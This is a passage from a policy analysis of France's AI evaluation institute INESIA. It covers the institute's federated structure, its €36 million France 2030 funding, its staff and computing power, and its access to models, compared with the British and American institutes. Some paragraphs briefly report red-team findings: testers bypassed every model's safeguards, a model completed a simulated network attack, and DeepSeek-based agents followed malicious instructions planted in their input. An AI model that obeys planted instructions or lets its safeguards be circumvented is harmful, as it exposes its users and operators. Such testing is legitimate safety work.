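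Public accounts of INESIA give little detail on how this steering works day to day, and it is unclear how often the departments and members meet, who prepares their decisions, or whether the members lend one another staff. These details would show whether INESIA can set priorities for its members or mainly gives a common name to work they would have done anyway. The joint analysis can't show which is true, because it was nearly finished when the institute opened.

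CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, calls in *AI and Cybersecurity* for a European network of public and private bodies, built around INESIA and Europe's leading AI laboratories, to evaluate AI models. The laboratories would bring specialists and computing power that INESIA's members may lack. But they also develop models, so INESIA would need rules to keep them from influencing tests of their own products or their competitors'.

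## Money, staff and powers compared with the British and American institutes

A large budget would make it easier for INESIA's members to get specialists and computing power. France has allocated much less to INESIA than Britain spends on its own institute, and by mid-2025 it had paid out none of the allocation.

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Like INESIA, neither is a separate legal entity. They differ from INESIA in that each belongs to a single department and has its own management.

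| | INESIA | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Federation of four public bodies, without legal personality | Part of a government department | Part of a federal agency |
| Parent department | None; the SGDSN and the DGE steer it jointly | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| Annual budget | No annual figure public; €36 million in total from France 2030 (June 2025) | £66 million, or about €76 million (2025) | Up to $10 million, or about €9 million (fiscal year 2024) |
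| Dedicated staff | None of its own; number assigned by members not public | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Unclear |
| Computing power | None of its own; members depend on their own or shared machines | Priority access to national supercomputers (2025) | Unclear |
| Access to unreleased models | No agreement announced (December 2026) | Yes, voluntary (since 2024) | Yes, under voluntary agreements (since 2024) |
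| Legal powers | None of its own; ANSSI certifies and qualifies security products | None over AI developers | None over AI developers |

The conversions use round rates of €1.15 to the pound and €0.87 to the dollar. The American figure is the least reliable guide to late 2026 because it is two years old and covers only the money Congress set aside for the institute by name. CAISI can also draw on the rest of NIST.

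### The €36 million from France 2030

The best evidence on INESIA's funding is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes. The court found that the government had planned to spend €36 million of France 2030 money on "evaluation and security of models", the budget line for creating INESIA. By 30 June 2025, five months after the launch, the State had neither committed nor paid any of it. The State also hadn't chosen an operator to receive and distribute the money, which INESIA needs before it can spend anything because it is a federation that cannot hold funds itself.

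INESIA's budget line was one of seven for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI, worth €221 million altogether. The State had committed all €185 million of the other six, so INESIA accounted for the whole shortfall. But INESIA's line was the newest by more than a year. The State had taken thirteen months to make its first commitment to one of the older projects, a European test facility for AI that runs on local devices, and about twenty months for a group of facilities serving particular industries. So five months without a commitment was not unusual for the French AI strategy. By the same date, the State had spent only 35% of the money for the strategy's second phase.

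The auditors do not say how many years the €36 million should last. It would come to €12 million a year over three years, or €7.2 million a year over five. The British institute's annual budget of €76 million is between six and eleven times as much, and about twice the entire French sum. The American figure of about €9 million falls between the two French estimates.

These comparisons probably understate France's resources slightly. The British budget covers the institute's salaries, whereas INESIA's members pay their permanent staff from their own budgets. The €36 million would therefore mostly pay for extra researchers, equipment and projects. The members do not publish how much staff time they contribute, so nobody outside government can work out INESIA's full cost.

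Inria's evaluation programme of September 2026 is the clearest sign that France 2030 money has begun to reach this field. LaLIST gives no duration for the €13.5 million programme, whose budget would come to €4.5 million a year over three years or €2.7 million a year over five. It may be part of the €36 million, since both come from France 2030 and cover the same subject, though no official has confirmed this. If it is part of that sum, €22.5 million would remain for everything else.

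### The members' own budgets

The budget documents of the departments and agencies around INESIA contain much larger figures. The government proposed €317.8 million for the SGDSN for 2026, according to *Direction de l'action du gouvernement* by Cadic and Vallet (2025), two senators on the defence committee. That money pays for the State's classified communications, the service that tracks foreign online interference (Viginum), technical programmes shared by several ministries, and ANSSI. It is not INESIA's budget, and the senators' breakdown has no line for the institute.

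ANSSI's share, excluding salaries, was €26.9 million, about 8% of the total. The senators describe this as stable because the original budget for 2025 contained the same amount. But ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* gives €44.2 million for that year, also excluding salaries, including €16.3 million that the government added in September for the national cybersecurity strategy. Unless the government made a similar addition in 2026, the agency had about two-fifths less to spend than in 2025.

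ANSSI had 658 staff in 2025, with 668 planned for 2026. That is several times the British institute's technical staff, but most of ANSSI's people do other work. In 2025 they dealt with 3,586 reports of possible security problems, confirmed 1,366 successful attacks, and issued 499 certificates and qualifications for products and services. The agency is also preparing to supervise many more organisations under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Cadic and Vallet complain that neither ANSSI nor the ministers responsible for it have set out which of these tasks the agency will do itself and which it will leave to others.

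The regulators that INESIA is supposed to support are also short of staff. In *Direction de l'action du gouvernement*, an opinion for the Senate's law committee, Masset (2025) reports that the CNIL estimated it needed fifteen more people in 2026 to apply the AI Act, and that the government's budget gave it none. Masset proposed adding ten. The CNIL would have little use for the tests that PEReN or LNE could run for it if it lacked the staff to open investigations and interpret the results.

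### The outlook for 2027

In July 2026 the government capped France 2030's 2027 spending at €4.0 billion, down from €4.4 billion in the 2026 budget, according to News Tank's *PLF 2027 plafond previsionnel de 318 MdE pour la Mires* (2026). The 2026 figure was already €1.1 billion lower than the government had once planned. INESIA's line is less than 1% of a single year's spending, so the State could easily protect it, but when money is short, a project with few commitments is easier to cut than one with signed contracts.

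Cybersecurity, by contrast, has gained at least political attention. Attackers stole data from the tax administration in the summer of 2026, and others disrupted refrigeration plants in an attack that the government attributed to Iran. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu presented a plan in response on 19 November. He admitted that ministries had for years preferred spending on new applications to spending on protecting them (info.gouv.fr, *Cybersécurité : l'État renforce la protection des Français*, 2026). From 2027, each ministry will have to reserve a minimum sum for cybersecurity. The plan also includes €200 million for AI, according to Boero's *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos* (2026), but it is unclear whether any of it will reach INESIA.

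New posts have not kept pace with the announcements. Two weeks after Lecornu's speech, La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to strengthen the services the attacks had hit and was creating posts only a few at a time. The amounts for 2027 were also uncertain, because the Assemblée nationale was preparing to reject the revenue part of the budget. LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi* points out that a rejection would benefit ANSSI by freeing time in the chamber for a cybersecurity bill that had waited more than a year for debate.

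### Computing power

Testing an advanced model can take a lot of computing power, especially when the testers run it themselves or have it attempt long tasks many times. The British institute has priority on national machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. France has a large public supercomputer for research, Jean Zay, near Paris. The State spent €40 million to expand its capacity from 37 to 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second).

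Time on the Jean Zay supercomputer is hard to get. The Cour des comptes estimated that demand was more than five times the supply, and cited the training and evaluation of large language models as a particular reason. A much bigger machine, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026. A guaranteed share of either machine would help INESIA's members more than a small cluster of their own, and would probably cost less.

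### Published results and access to models

The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. That November, it and the American institute published the results of their joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. INESIA's first publications took more than 22 months to appear.

Britain's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows that a permanent testing team can measure how models change over time. It draws on two years of tests of more than thirty models. In early 2024, models completed roughly a tenth of the cyber tasks that the institute rated as apprentice level, and by 2025 they completed about half. The testers got round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the effort required grew, from about ten minutes with one model to more than seven hours with another released six months later.

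The gap in access became obvious in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it. The British institute was able to test the model and found that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. CIANum was concerned that almost all the organisations with access were American, and thought this raised a serious question about French and European capacity to evaluate models.

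The American institute has obtained access to companies' models through voluntary agreements. It signed the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A company could refuse to renew its agreement, but the US government is a major customer, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. INESIA has less to offer an American developer, and would need several signatures on any agreement that covered all its members.

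Some of CAISI's best-known work needed no agreement. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The American government competes with China and has an interest in such a result, so independent laboratories should repeat the test. INESIA's members could do so, and could test the open models of the French company Mistral the same way. Their lack of access to unreleased models doesn't explain why they published so little before December 2026.

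### Whether the federation has worked

Supporters of the federation can point to the expertise it brought together, such as LNE's long experience in evaluation. A new agency would have had to recruit its specialists, probably from the same bodies. But most of this experience is with narrower AI systems and ordinary software, whereas the British institute recruited staff specifically to test advanced models.

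Speed is a weaker argument for the federation than it seemed at the launch. The government was able to open INESIA days before the Paris summit because it avoided creating a new legal entity. But Britain and the United States also created their institutes without passing a law, and each placed its institute inside an existing department and gave it its own staff. France could have done the same at LNE or Inria. The federation may even have slowed the work, since the State still had to decide which body would receive the money.

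The federation was also meant to prevent duplication. It has probably done so among the four members, but France also pays for AI testing through other channels. The Cour des comptes lists €32.3 million for European test facilities, nearly as much as INESIA's €36 million. Start-ups can use some of these facilities free of charge to test systems for hospitals, farms, cities or factories and check that they comply with the rules. The auditors add that France coordinates a project to prepare EU testing facilities for the AI Act. Although these services help companies develop products and INESIA works for the State, their tests may be very similar, and it would be wasteful for each programme to develop its own.

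The most serious objection to INESIA is that it has no dedicated staff. When a ministry suffers a cyber-attack, ANSSI's managers will reasonably move people from long-term AI research to the emergency, and there were several emergencies in 2026. ANSSI also faced heavy demand for its AI assessments that year. INESIA has no director who could refuse to release an engineer, because the engineer works for ANSSI.

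One reply to this objection is that people who deal with real attacks may design more realistic tests than a separate team would, particularly now that attackers use AI themselves. Another is that France 2030 money could pay for researchers at Inria or LNE to work full-time on INESIA's work, without changing the institute's form. Whether that has happened is not public. A published list of full-time posts would answer much of the objection.

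INESIA has also had little public visibility. Even official documents make small errors about when it began. Masset dates its creation to 3 February 2025 and ANSSI places the government's announcement on 10 and 11 February, but the launch took place on 31 January. The British institute's name, director and publications are easy to find, whereas a foreign company looking for a French partner would not know which of INESIA's four members to call. However, France was still the only EU member state in the international network in late 2025, according to the Cour des comptes. The publications of December 2026 should also make INESIA more visible.

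The auditors ask the government to put INESIA and the commitments made at the Paris summit into practice, and to define an international strategy so that France can influence evaluation, security and technical standards. They do not recommend replacing the federation. In April 2026, CIANum went further and proposed a European network. Several governments together would find it easier to negotiate with American developers. But the network would add partners to an already complicated institute, so someone would need the authority to choose which models to test and who tests them.

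Such a network might also benefit from a legal power that no national institute has. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. If it appointed specialists from INESIA's members, they could examine models whose developers had never agreed to work with France, though mainly ones already on the European market.
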